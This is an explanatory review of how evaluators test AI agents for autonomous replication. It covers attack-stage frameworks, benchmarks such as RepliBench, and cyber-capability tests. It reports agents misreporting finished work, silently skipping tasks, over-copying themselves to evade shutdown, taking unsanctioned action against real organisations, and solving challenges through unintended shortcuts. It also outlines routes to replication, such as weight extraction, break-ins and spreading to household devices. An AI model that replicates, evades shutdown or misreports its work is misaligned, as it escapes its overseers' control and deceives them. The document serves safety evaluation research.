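# Stage-by-stage evaluation of autonomous replication in AI agents

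## What autonomous replication is and how defenders divide an attack into stages

In autonomous replication, an AI agent obtains computing power, uses it to run a working copy of itself and keeps that copy running without human control. An agent here is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks rather than only answering questions. AI developers and government institutes test for autonomous replication because an agent that managed it would be hard to switch off. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that containing such an agent would require disabling every copy.

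An agent has two parts, and a copy needs both. The weights are the files of learned numbers that make up the model, and they must be present wherever the model runs. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that lets the model act, for example by running commands and keeping notes. A replica is a copy of the model and harness running on another machine. That machine needs suitable hardware. The largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that Air and colleagues tested ran on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Some agents cannot copy themselves, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Air and colleagues had those models install an open-weight model instead, so strictly, those runs measure the ability to replicate a different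 model.

Definitions of autonomous replication differ on where the process begins, so the number of stages depends on the definition used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with its weights, application code and supporting software, on other machines without human supervision. This definition doesn't cover how the agent gets access to those machines, whereas Air and colleagues treat breaking into the machine as half of the process.

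Much of the present testing goes back to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described a cluster of abilities they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent has it to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. They left out the ability to steal the weights from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if someone else leaked or stole them. They worried that once a system could multiply outside human control, an assessment would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time.

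Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a simulated phishing attack. They picked tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they often made sensible plans and got through many of the individual steps. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of replicating in the wild, but that they could not rule it out for near-future agents based on these tests. In November 2024, METR published a post on what it called the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues summarize the model as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

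All of this concerns whether an agent can replicate when told to (capability), not whether it tries unprompted (propensity). Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only capability, so when an agent refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal to let the run continue. In one phishing run, the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions.

Capability and propensity can change separately. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Propensity tests complicate that second finding a little. In the experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of the framework above, the agent looks after a service on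 a cluster of machines. Its instructions don't ask for replication, but heavy load or scarce resources give it a motive. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports a 100% replication rate for at least one model in a similar test, and also a model that stopped replicating entirely once the instructions forbade it to consume cluster resources. Starting extra copies is an ordinary way to cope with load, though, so this behaviour is arguably closer to overzealous administration than to escape.

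Propensity affects whether an agent attempts to replicate. Dividing the attempt into stages, an idea that comes from people who defend computer networks, is mostly a way to study capability.

### The cyber kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out the cyber kill chain at Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, drawing on intrusions that its incident response team observed between 2004 and 2010. They borrowed the term from US military doctrine on targeting, which runs from finding a target to assessing the effects of a strike. It is a "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. Their version has seven stages:

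1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder combines remote-access software with a means of exploiting a flaw.
3. Delivery: the intruder gets the package to the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the intruder plants software that keeps access open.
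6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the intruder controls, which gives the intruder live access.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came for, typically taking data.

Hutchins and colleagues described an intrusion as a series of stages, all of which the intruder has to complete. A defender can therefore stop the attack at any stage, since "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary." They were arguing against their profession's conventional approach to incident response, which began after the break-in and treated the flaw that let the intruder in as the thing to fix.

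Three intrusion attempts in a single campaign illustrate this. In December the defenders block the delivery, then study the failed attempt and find a previously unknown exploit that they had no protection against. In March the intruder reuses the exploit but changes the packaging and delivery, which gets round the earlier defences. By June the defenders have layered protections from weaponization to command and control. Each attempt ran into at least one mitigation. A new exploit greatly improves one stage of an attack, but it helps little if the intruder repeats old methods at the others.

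This argument holds only if the intruder has no way around the blocked stage and the defender has a defense in place there. Hutchins and colleagues also separate detection from mitigation, since seeing an intruder does not by itself stop one. An analyst who detects an intruder late in the chain has to assume that all the earlier stages succeeded.

### MITRE ATT&CK

The stages of the kill chain are broad. "Installation", for example, covers many different actions, and defenders need to know which ones to look for. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started ATT&CK in 2013 to supply that detail in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. Its main division, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is between tactics, the "why" of an attack, and techniques, the "how". A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a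 way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. One technique can serve several tactics.

MITRE lists 15 tactics for company networks:

- reconnaissance;
- resource development, which means establishing the resources an operation will need;
- initial access;
- execution, or running malicious code;
- persistence, or keeping a foothold;
- privilege escalation, or gaining higher-level permissions;
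- stealth;
- defense impairment, which means breaking security tools so that defenders cannot see what is happening or trust what they see;
- credential access;
- discovery, or working out what the surrounding environment contains;
- lateral movement from one part of the network to another;
- collection of data;
- command and control;
- exfiltration, or stealing the data;
- impact, which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

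Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, still had 15 tactics, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Older sources list 14 because defense evasion was a single tactic until version 19 split it into stealth and defense impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

MITRE describes its tactics as unordered, although the list starts with reconnaissance and ends with impact, and contrasts them with the ordered phases of the kill chain. It adds that a single intrusion may not include every tactic, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An intruder may return to discovery several times and never attempt impact.

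Neither an attacker nor a defender has to work through every technique in ATT&CK. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), who describe the framework's design in *MITRE ATT&CK*, warn against treating it as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic. Looking up a machine's network settings is in the catalogue because intruders do it, but technicians also do it when fixing a faulty connection, so an alarm each time would be useless. MITRE originally measured success by how well defenders detected behaviour that was already documented.

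The number of ATT&CK techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to how dangerous the attacker is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity into ATT&CK techniques and gave each account a risk score. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27). The account with the maximum score had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Anthropic devised the score itself, so this is evidence about one way of rating risk.

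### Three ways to report a result

Evaluators who divide a replication attempt into stages use milestones to tell when a run has passed each one. A milestone is an event they can check, such as the agent logging in, the files arriving, or the replica answering a query. Evaluators can calculate three different rates from the same milestones, and confusing these rates leads to wrong conclusions.

Take an invented test with 100 runs and four stages.

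| Stage | Runs that complete it | Cumulative rate | Transition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain a machine | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Copy the files | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| 3. Start the replica | 15 | 15% | 25% |
| 4. Keep it running | 12 | 12% | 80% |

The cumulative rate is the share of all counted runs that reach a milestone. The transition rate is the share that reach it among those that reached the one before, so for stage 3 it is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs that complete every stage, here 12%. If no run can skip a stage, it equals the product of the transition rates:

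0.80 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.12

The agent's bottleneck, the stage that most limits success on the whole chain, is stage 3. Stage 4 has the lowest cumulative rate, at 12%, but the agent handles it well whenever it gets that far. Doubling the transition rate at stage 3 would double the end-to-end rate to 24% if the other rates held, whereas a perfect stage 1 would raise it only to 15%. An agent that failed 88 times at stage 1 and never afterwards would also score 12% overall but have little in common with this one. The formula is also another form of the kill chain argument, since the product is zero if any factor is zero.

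The table makes the late-stage rates look better supported than they are. The 80% rate for stage 4 comes from 15 runs, which may have been unusually easy or lucky.

In one set of runs by Air and colleagues, 64% gained full control of the target machine and 26% both gained control and located the model files. The 26% is a cumulative rate. The transition rate, which is the share of runs with full control that went on to locate the files, is about 40%. Air and colleagues counted only the 47 runs in which the model did not refuse, and 9 of those (19%) produced a working replica. Out of all 124 runs, the rate would be 7%. The 19% figure is the better estimate of capability, because the 7% figure also depends on the model's willingness.

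The assumption that no run skips a stage can also fail in practice. Against another target, 94% of runs gained full control but only 79% had logged in by the expected route, because the target's flaw allowed a more direct route. A transition rate calculated from those two figures would exceed 100%.

### From describing intruders to measuring agents

Both frameworks describe human attackers. Hutchins and colleagues wrote about "manually operated" intrusions and contrasted them with self-spreading viruses and worms, a risk that antivirus technology had by then greatly reduced. In their sixth stage, the intruder is a person typing at a keyboard. The kill chain was not designed for a replicating agent, which spreads like a worm but chooses its next move as a person would. Two of the abilities on METR's list, earning money and buying computing power with it, need not involve an intrusion. The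 kill chain also ends once the intruder reaches the objective, whereas a replica that tries to copy itself again returns to the first stage.

ATT&CK has a related difficulty, since most of its entries come from publicly reported incidents. Guru and colleagues, using version 18, found that every action they observed fitted an existing category, but that the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent linking the stages on its own, which set the most dangerous accounts apart. Version 20 has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

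Despite this, evaluators have divided attacks into parts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adapts both frameworks for use on AI models at Google DeepMind, and RepliBench, a set of tests also from 2025, splits replication into component skills. Defenders use stages to find where a block would stop an intruder, whereas an evaluator who sees an agent stop at stage 3 has to decide whether it lacks the ability, had a poor harness, or met an obstacle that exists only in the test. Stages drawn up to describe human intrusions and place defences may therefore not measure what an agent can do.

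## How replication tests divide the task

The main replication tests start with the goal, a working replica outside human control, rather than with the kill chain or ATT&CK. Their tasks were chosen by working backwards from that goal to what an agent would need to reach it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken this approach furthest with *RepliBench*, a benchmark released in April 2025 that divides replication into 20 families of tasks.

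### RepliBench and its fault tree

AISI used a modified form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how something like a reactor could fail. The engineer puts the unwanted event at the top of a diagram, lists the events that could lead to it, and breaks each of those down in the same way until the events at the bottom are simple enough to test or estimate. Branches join at AND gates, where the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, or at OR gates, where any one of them is enough. For example, a fire needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source (AND), but the ignition source can be a faulty switch or a dropped cigarette (OR).

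In AISI's tree the event at the top is successful autonomous replication. Directly below it are four abilities that an agent would need, which AISI calls domains:

- obtaining weights, which means extracting its own weights from a controlled environment;
- replicating onto compute, or deploying itself on new systems;
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies;
- persistence, which means keeping access to that computing power and staying out of human control for long periods.

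AISI broke these down further into abilities it could test and made a family of tasks for each. (Its summary gives the total as 86 tasks in one place and 65 in another.) The tasks range from creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment to building a system that controls a whole network of machines. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and phone verification. In another, it tries to move a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. The "recursive replication" family comes closest to the whole process. The agent deploys a copy of a model and harness across a network of machines, and the evaluators check whether that copy can do the same.

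The four domains are not quite stages, since an agent could obtain money before or after it obtains weights, and each task begins from a starting point that the evaluators have prepared. A RepliBench score is therefore most like a transition rate, except that a true transition rate applies to an agent that has completed all the earlier steps itself and must deal with any problems it created along the way.

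### What the scores showed

AISI tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants.

Pass@10 is conventionally the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

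and a score of 50% needs a *p* of only about 6.7%, or one success in fifteen tries. That is a generous standard, and whether it is too generous depends on the task. An agent can repeat a botched software installation at little cost. It may not get a second chance at an identity check if the company closes the account, or at taking weights if the first attempt alerts the developer. For tasks like those, the success rate on a single attempt is the more useful number.

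The models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They were weak at replicating onto compute and at persistence. They particularly struggled to set up a robust, lasting deployment from scratch and to get weights past the more realistic defences.

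They also failed completely at a simple "know your customer" check, the identity check that banks and payment companies run on new clients. The models otherwise did well at obtaining resources, the domain that includes this check, so the failure isn't visible in the domain's good average. How much the failure matters depends on where the check sits in the tree. If an agent can pay for computing power only through a regulated company, the check is one input to an AND gate, and failing it blocks everything above. If the agent can pay in cryptocurrency instead, it has failed on only one branch of an OR gate. AISI took the result to mean that an agent without human helpers would face a significant barrier to using the traditional financial system, but expected the barrier to weaken because image generation had improved since the tests.

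Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, quietly skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and stop early despite instructions not to. Evaluators can exclude open refusals from the count, but quiet omissions are harder to deal with because they look the same as a lack of skill in the score.

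All of this describes models from early 2025 or before. The rise from 5% to 60% that the UK AI Security Institute later reported is based on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, which together cover all four domains. Two models, which the institute doesn't name, had passed 60% by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and still struggled to replicate onto new machines and keep access to them.

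Public scores for named models are older still. The *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, an independent tracking site, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68% and is marked as not updated for 13 months. Old results are probably a poor guide to current models. Air and colleagues gave successive versions of Claude Opus a single hack-and-replicate task, and the success rate rose from 6% for a model released in May 2025 to 81% for one released in February 2026.

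### What failing or passing a part proves

AISI claims that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate," provided its breakdown of replication is right. Under that condition the reasoning is sound, so the benchmark's results can support a safety argument based on inability.

In practice, a failed test is weaker evidence than that suggests, because the agent may have refused, had a poor harness, or been unlucky. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing ten in a row (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

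The larger worry is that the tree itself could be missing something. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a tree lists two ways for an agent to get a machine, earning the money and persuading someone to donate it, and that the agent succeeds at these with probabilities of 0% and 10%. Either will do, so the tree puts its chance of getting a machine at 10%. Now suppose the designers forgot that the agent could also break into a machine, and that it would succeed at this 60% of the time. If the three are independent, the real figure is

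1 − (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.64

or more than six times the estimate. Leaving out an alternative route always makes the agent look less capable than it is. Leaving out a requirement has the opposite effect, because the agent can then pass every listed test and still lack something it needs.

Extracting weights from a developer's servers is hard, but replicating an open-weight model doesn't require it. A few of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from a public site instead of copying them from the machine they were running on, though nobody had suggested it.

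Another route avoids cloud providers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. Their team at Anthropic bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. An agent that took over such devices would not need to open a cloud account, pay or pass an identity check, so failing those tasks in RepliBench wouldn't be evidence that it couldn't spread this way.

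Spreading this way would be slow. The model on the TV boxes produced less than half a token (a word or piece of a word) per second, and Stanciuc reports that each new copy would probably take a day or more. Criminals have infected over two million devices, mostly of this type, with ordinary malware. A network that size would have about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre chips. So RepliBench's tasks may still cover the ways an agent could build a large and capable population of replicas, even if they don't cover every way it could make a single copy.

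Failing one part is stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than passing every part is that it can. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. In a real attempt, the agent has to carry the result of each step into the next, notice when an earlier step only half worked, and keep track of its task over a long run, all without anyone stopping it. Zhou and Freeman found that small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

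The gap seems to close as models improve. Zhou and Freeman report that the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Stanciuc notes, however, that the researchers had made the break-in easy and used emulated devices.

### Tests that start with access

A test can also run end to end but start at a late stage. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems this way, each a different model in the same harness. They defined self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functions "on a target device which it has access to". The instructions gave the agent this access by including credentials for a small authentication service, which then supplied a new machine.

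From there the agent had to transfer its weights and harness, install the software they needed, start the model and start the harness, all without help. The researchers left some required packages off the list that came with the system, so the agent also had to work out what was missing. A run counted as a success if both the model and the harness were running on the new machine and responded to a request.

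Eleven of the 32 systems managed this in at least one of their ten trials. Two of them, built on models with 123 billion and 32 billion parameters, succeeded in seven. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69. The individual rates are rough because each system had only ten trials. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

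Pan and colleagues presented this as a correction to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that their models could do only a few of the key sub-tasks. The models in the new study replicated despite ranking well below the companies' own on public leaderboards, so the researchers inferred that the companies' harnesses hadn't brought out what their models could do. That may partly explain the different results, but the tasks also differed. In the tests by METR, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that the researchers compared with their own, agents dealt with a cloud provider or a bitcoin wallet and then installed a small public model. Pan and colleagues gave agents the credentials and required a copy of the agent's own model. Their test was therefore stricter about what counted as a replica but more lenient about how the agent got a machine. METR's original description of autonomous replication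 and adaptation includes earning money and buying computing power with it, and none of the 11 systems would qualify on this evidence.

Pan and colleagues also reported a milestone score, the average number of milestones each system reached. This average shows that a system made progress but not where it stopped. A system that completes every milestone in half its runs and none in the other half gets the same score as one that always stops halfway.

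*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, the study in which agents had a motive to replicate but no instruction to, begins even later. Its 21 models worked as agents on a cluster of machines that they already had permission to manage. The four milestones are analysing the situation, forming an intent to act, replicating, and completing the task. The first two come before any copying, which suits a study of propensity. In the load-balancing version, an agent reaches the replication milestone just by requesting more instances, which the cluster's software then starts. A 100% replication rate here and a 70% rate in the test by Pan and colleagues come from very different tasks.

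The milestones also could not distinguish cautious agents from reckless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both replicated in all ten load-balancing trials, but Claude never made more copies than the task required, while Qwen made too many every time. In a variant of the scenario where an outside process was shutting down the agent's service, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials.

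That second scenario had a harder final milestone, which required the agent to set up a new, separate deployment that the shutdown process would not reach. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode started new copies in every trial but reached this milestone in only 10% of them. In the other trials, it added copies to a deployment that was already being dismantled. The models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI ran on outside servers throughout, so their "replicas" did not include the weights, although the study's definition of self-replication requires them.

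*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tests smaller pieces of replication in five separate tasks, ranging from duplicating the agent's code in the same folder to copying it into a neighbouring container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine). Two of the tasks, keeping a background process alive and scheduling a restart, concern persistence. None involves the model's weights. Across eight models, agents completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task (65%).

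The researchers then combined speed, success, resource use and other factors into one score per model, but the resulting ranking is a poor guide to which models could copy themselves to another container. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two of the five tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all five, yet they tied for first place with 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed all five but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and went over its resource budget on two of them.

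The table compares what these tests require of the agent with what they give it. "Granted" means the evaluators supplied what was needed or did the work themselves.

| Test | Getting a machine | Getting the weights | Copying and starting the replica | Keeping it running | All in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, by AISI | Tested, with simulated services | Tested | Tested | Tested | No |
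| Pan and colleagues | Mostly granted: credentials supplied | Granted | Tested | Only in a separate scenario | Yes, after access |
| *Dive into the Agent Matrix* | Granted | Granted, or left on outside servers | Largely done by the cluster | Tested in one of two scenarios | Yes, after access |
| SOCK, by Raizada and colleagues | Granted | Omitted | Code only | Tested in a basic form | No |
| Air and colleagues | Tested by break-in, on an easy target | Granted, but the agent had to find them | Tested | Omitted | Yes |

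None of the five tests covers the whole task in a single run. Only RepliBench includes earning or paying for computing power, and it tests this separately from the rest. Similar labels can also refer to different tasks. "Resource acquisition" in the study by Pan and colleagues means logging in with credentials the agent already has, while "obtaining resources" in RepliBench includes raising money and passing identity checks, so a result for one does not predict a result for the other.

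### Why so much is simulated

Evaluators grant or simulate the early parts mainly because the real versions would involve real people and companies. An agent that passes a genuine identity check with fabricated documents commits fraud, and one that raises money from strangers deceives them. AISI ran all its tests in a sealed environment and used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. Pan and colleagues gave ethical reasons for building their own authentication service instead of using a commercial one. A simulated environment is also easy to reset, so every run can start from the same point. Raizada and colleagues left out buying computing power because access to money and outside suppliers was too complex to simulate.

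In July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test of whether a new OpenAI model would behave similarly. AISI used language models to simulate the entire scenario, so the agent's actions could not affect anything outside it.

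Simulation distorts the results, but it's hard to say in which direction. A simulated donor may be easier to persuade than a real one, and a mock identity check is simpler than a bank's. But some models in RepliBench refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was artificial, and they might not have refused in a real one. The distortion is probably worst for the parts that depend on other people, such as raising money. Installing software and starting a model are much the same in a test as outside it.

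### Where intrusion frameworks fit

Parts of this work would look familiar to ATT&CK users. Taking weights from a guarded server is exfiltration, and RepliBench has a task family called "command and control", the same name as an ATT&CK tactic. The exploitation half of the test by Air and colleagues is an ordinary intrusion, and they chose its flaws from a standard list of common web application weaknesses.

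ATT&CK fits the other stages poorly. Earning money, opening an account, passing an identity check and running a model on a rented server don't require a break-in. The nearest ATT&CK tactic is resource development, which covers getting resources to prepare for an operation against someone else. In replication, getting the computing power can be the main achievement, and there may be no victim's network. Starting a model on the new machine is ordinary system administration, whether the agent has rented the machine or stolen it.

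ATT&CK, SOCK and RepliBench use "persistence" to mean different things. In ATT&CK, it means keeping a foothold in someone else's network. In SOCK, it means that a process survives or restarts. In RepliBench, it includes staying out of human control for long periods, which an agent on rented machines could do just by paying the bill. An evaluator who grouped all three under one tactic would be combining different abilities.

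Each of the five tests divides the task differently, so using ATT&CK to compare their results would require deciding which category each task belongs in, and some tasks wouldn't fit well in any. The framework is more useful for identifying what replication tests leave out. ATT&CK treats stealth and defense impairment as separate tactics because real intruders face defenders. Air and colleagues used targets with no defensive layers, and in the main test by Pan and colleagues, the only substitute for a defender was a time limit representing how long a human supervisor might take to notice.

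## How attack-chain frameworks have been used to test AI models

Evaluators have used the kill chain and ATT&CK much more to test AI models for hacking than for replication. The hacking results are relevant to replication because an agent can get computing power by breaking into a machine. They are also a test of the broader idea that results sorted by stage are more useful than a single score.

### Google DeepMind's framework

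Rodriguez and colleagues thought that existing tests gave defenders little to act on. If a model does well on a puzzle about working out what a program does without its source code, a company still doesn't know whether to buy different security tools, change how it responds to incidents, or do nothing. They designed their four-step framework to turn test results into advice on where to spend a limited security budget.

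The first is to collect attacks that resemble real ones. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues combined these with incident databases, security companies' public write-ups and the views of outside experts. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This gave them seven typical attack chains, although their list names only six: phishing, malware, denial of service (knocking a service offline), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection (attacking a database through a website) and zero-day attacks (using a flaw that nobody has yet reported).

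The evaluators then look for bottlenecks, which are stages where human attackers face significant hurdles and defenders therefore have a better chance of stopping them. For each stage of each chain, they assess how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. An AI agent's bottleneck may be at a different stage.

The cost figures come from expert judgement. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each of the seven kill chain stages had cost. The company then estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. The cost figures are rough because so few experts assessed each attack.

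In the third step, evaluators build tests aimed at the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges, avoiding public ones that a model might have seen in training. Ideally, such tests would measure how much faster someone can complete a stage with the model, how often the model succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

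The fourth step combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", which may give more weight to common or critical attacks. For the one model they tested, however, Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates and a heat map of where costs might fall. They did not report hours or money saved, which is what the framework is meant to measure. Estimating those savings from the 2025 results requires several assumptions.

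### Why a cheaper stage matters

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that many serious attacks are rare because one or two stages are expensive. Finding a zero-day flaw, for example, can take specialists months. If a model makes that stage cheap, more attackers can afford to try the attack, and those who already could can attack more targets. The researchers compare their approach to measuring inflation, in that evaluators would track the cost of a fixed set of attacks as models improve, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

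Suppose an attack takes 100 days of skilled work: 10 on reconnaissance, 70 on developing an exploit and 20 on everything else. (These numbers are invented.) A model that does all the reconnaissance for free reduces the total to 90 days. A model that does none of the reconnaissance but cuts exploit development by 80% reduces it to 44. In general, if stage *i* costs *c*ᵢ and the model removes a share *r*ᵢ of that cost, then

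total saving = *c*₁*r*₁ + *c*₂*r*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*r*ₙ

so a good score at a cheap stage matters much less than a moderate score at an expensive one. In the example, exploit development now takes 14 days and "everything else" has become the largest cost. The evaluators would have to look for the bottleneck again.

Measuring *r* is the difficult part. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, agrees that AI can reduce parts of an attacker's work, but notes that how much depends on the target's complexity, the available tools, the operator's skill and the realism of the environment. A saving measured on a simple test system may therefore be smaller on a real one. Days of work are also a poor measure for a novice who can't complete a stage at all, because reliable help with that stage makes the attack possible for them.

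The cost argument fits a human attacker with an AI assistant better than it fits autonomous replication, because costs add across stages while success rates multiply. A model that does 90% of an attack is very useful to a criminal who can do the rest, but an agent working alone fails if it can't finish. A model's cost score could therefore rise a lot while its chance of replicating unaided stayed at zero. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes a similar distinction between AI that assists an attacker and AI that is the main operator, and argues that evaluators need to test the second kind on a full kill chain.

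### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, released by Google in December 2024. In each challenge, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated system within 30 commands. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Across all challenges, it succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). The researchers judged that it could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor give much help with a high-impact one.

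They also reported results for four groups of skills, but only as percentages. The last column therefore shows the counts that would produce those percentages if each challenge belonged to one group.

| Skill | Share of challenges solved | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, or staying hidden | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
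| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

These counts add up to 50 challenges but only 11 successes, one fewer than the paper's total. The paper also lists a challenge labelled hard as solved, although its totals include no successes on hard challenges. These discrepancies matter because the groups are so small. One more success in vulnerability exploitation would double the success rate there to 12.5%.

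The individual challenges give much less support than the table seems to for the conclusion that the model was much better at hiding than at breaking in. All six solved evasion challenges are versions of two exercises, in which the agent had to search or encrypt a large set of files without setting off a detector. The versions differ in the detector and in how much the agent knew about it. All six counted equally as solved, although the agent succeeded in 44% and 50% of attempts on the two easy versions, where it had full information about a simple detector, and in 5% to 10% on the other four.

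The groups also differ in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those tasks usually don't need a long series of error-free commands. The model often made small mistakes, such as inventing an option that a program doesn't have, and longer tasks give it more chances to make them. In exploitation challenges, it failed mostly because it relied on generic strategies. So part of the gap between 40% and 6.25% probably comes from task length. A fair comparison would need equally difficult tasks at each stage, and it isn't obvious what equal difficulty means for skills as different as hiding and breaking in.

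It is also not always clear which stage a challenge belongs to. Rodriguez and colleagues classify exploiting a public-facing application as weaponization, and using a software flaw to gain higher permissions as delivery. Both would fit the kill chain's exploitation stage at least as well. Relabeling a few such challenges could noticeably change the rate for a stage.

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash was "moderately effective" at helping attackers keep their access and avoid detection. Six successes on two exercises, most of them unreliable, are weak evidence for this. Their other conclusion, that AI evaluations tend to neglect evasion and persistence, is better supported because it concerns which tests exist and doesn't depend on how the model performed.

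The biggest limitation for studying replication is that the challenges were separate. Some included several steps in a small simulated network, but no run had to carry the result of one challenge into the next. The product of the four rates in the table, about 0.08%, is therefore not the chance of a complete attack. The rates are shares of different challenges, each with its own prepared starting point, so like RepliBench scores they are not true transition rates. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly criticizes traditional cyber benchmarks for using isolated tasks, which miss how the steps of a real campaign depend on one another.

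### Results since then

Google DeepMind kept using the challenges, and later models soon beat the 2025 scores. By November 2025, the company was focusing on the 12 hard challenges. Its Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google DeepMind counted them after its experts decided that the model could probably have solved them properly.

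The company had expected the original challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 new ones. Each simulates a complete attack, in which the agent might have to gather information, exploit a flaw, explore the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Together they cover all seven attack chains. Gemini 3 Pro did not solve any of them, even though the evaluators make between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and count it as solved if one attempt succeeds.

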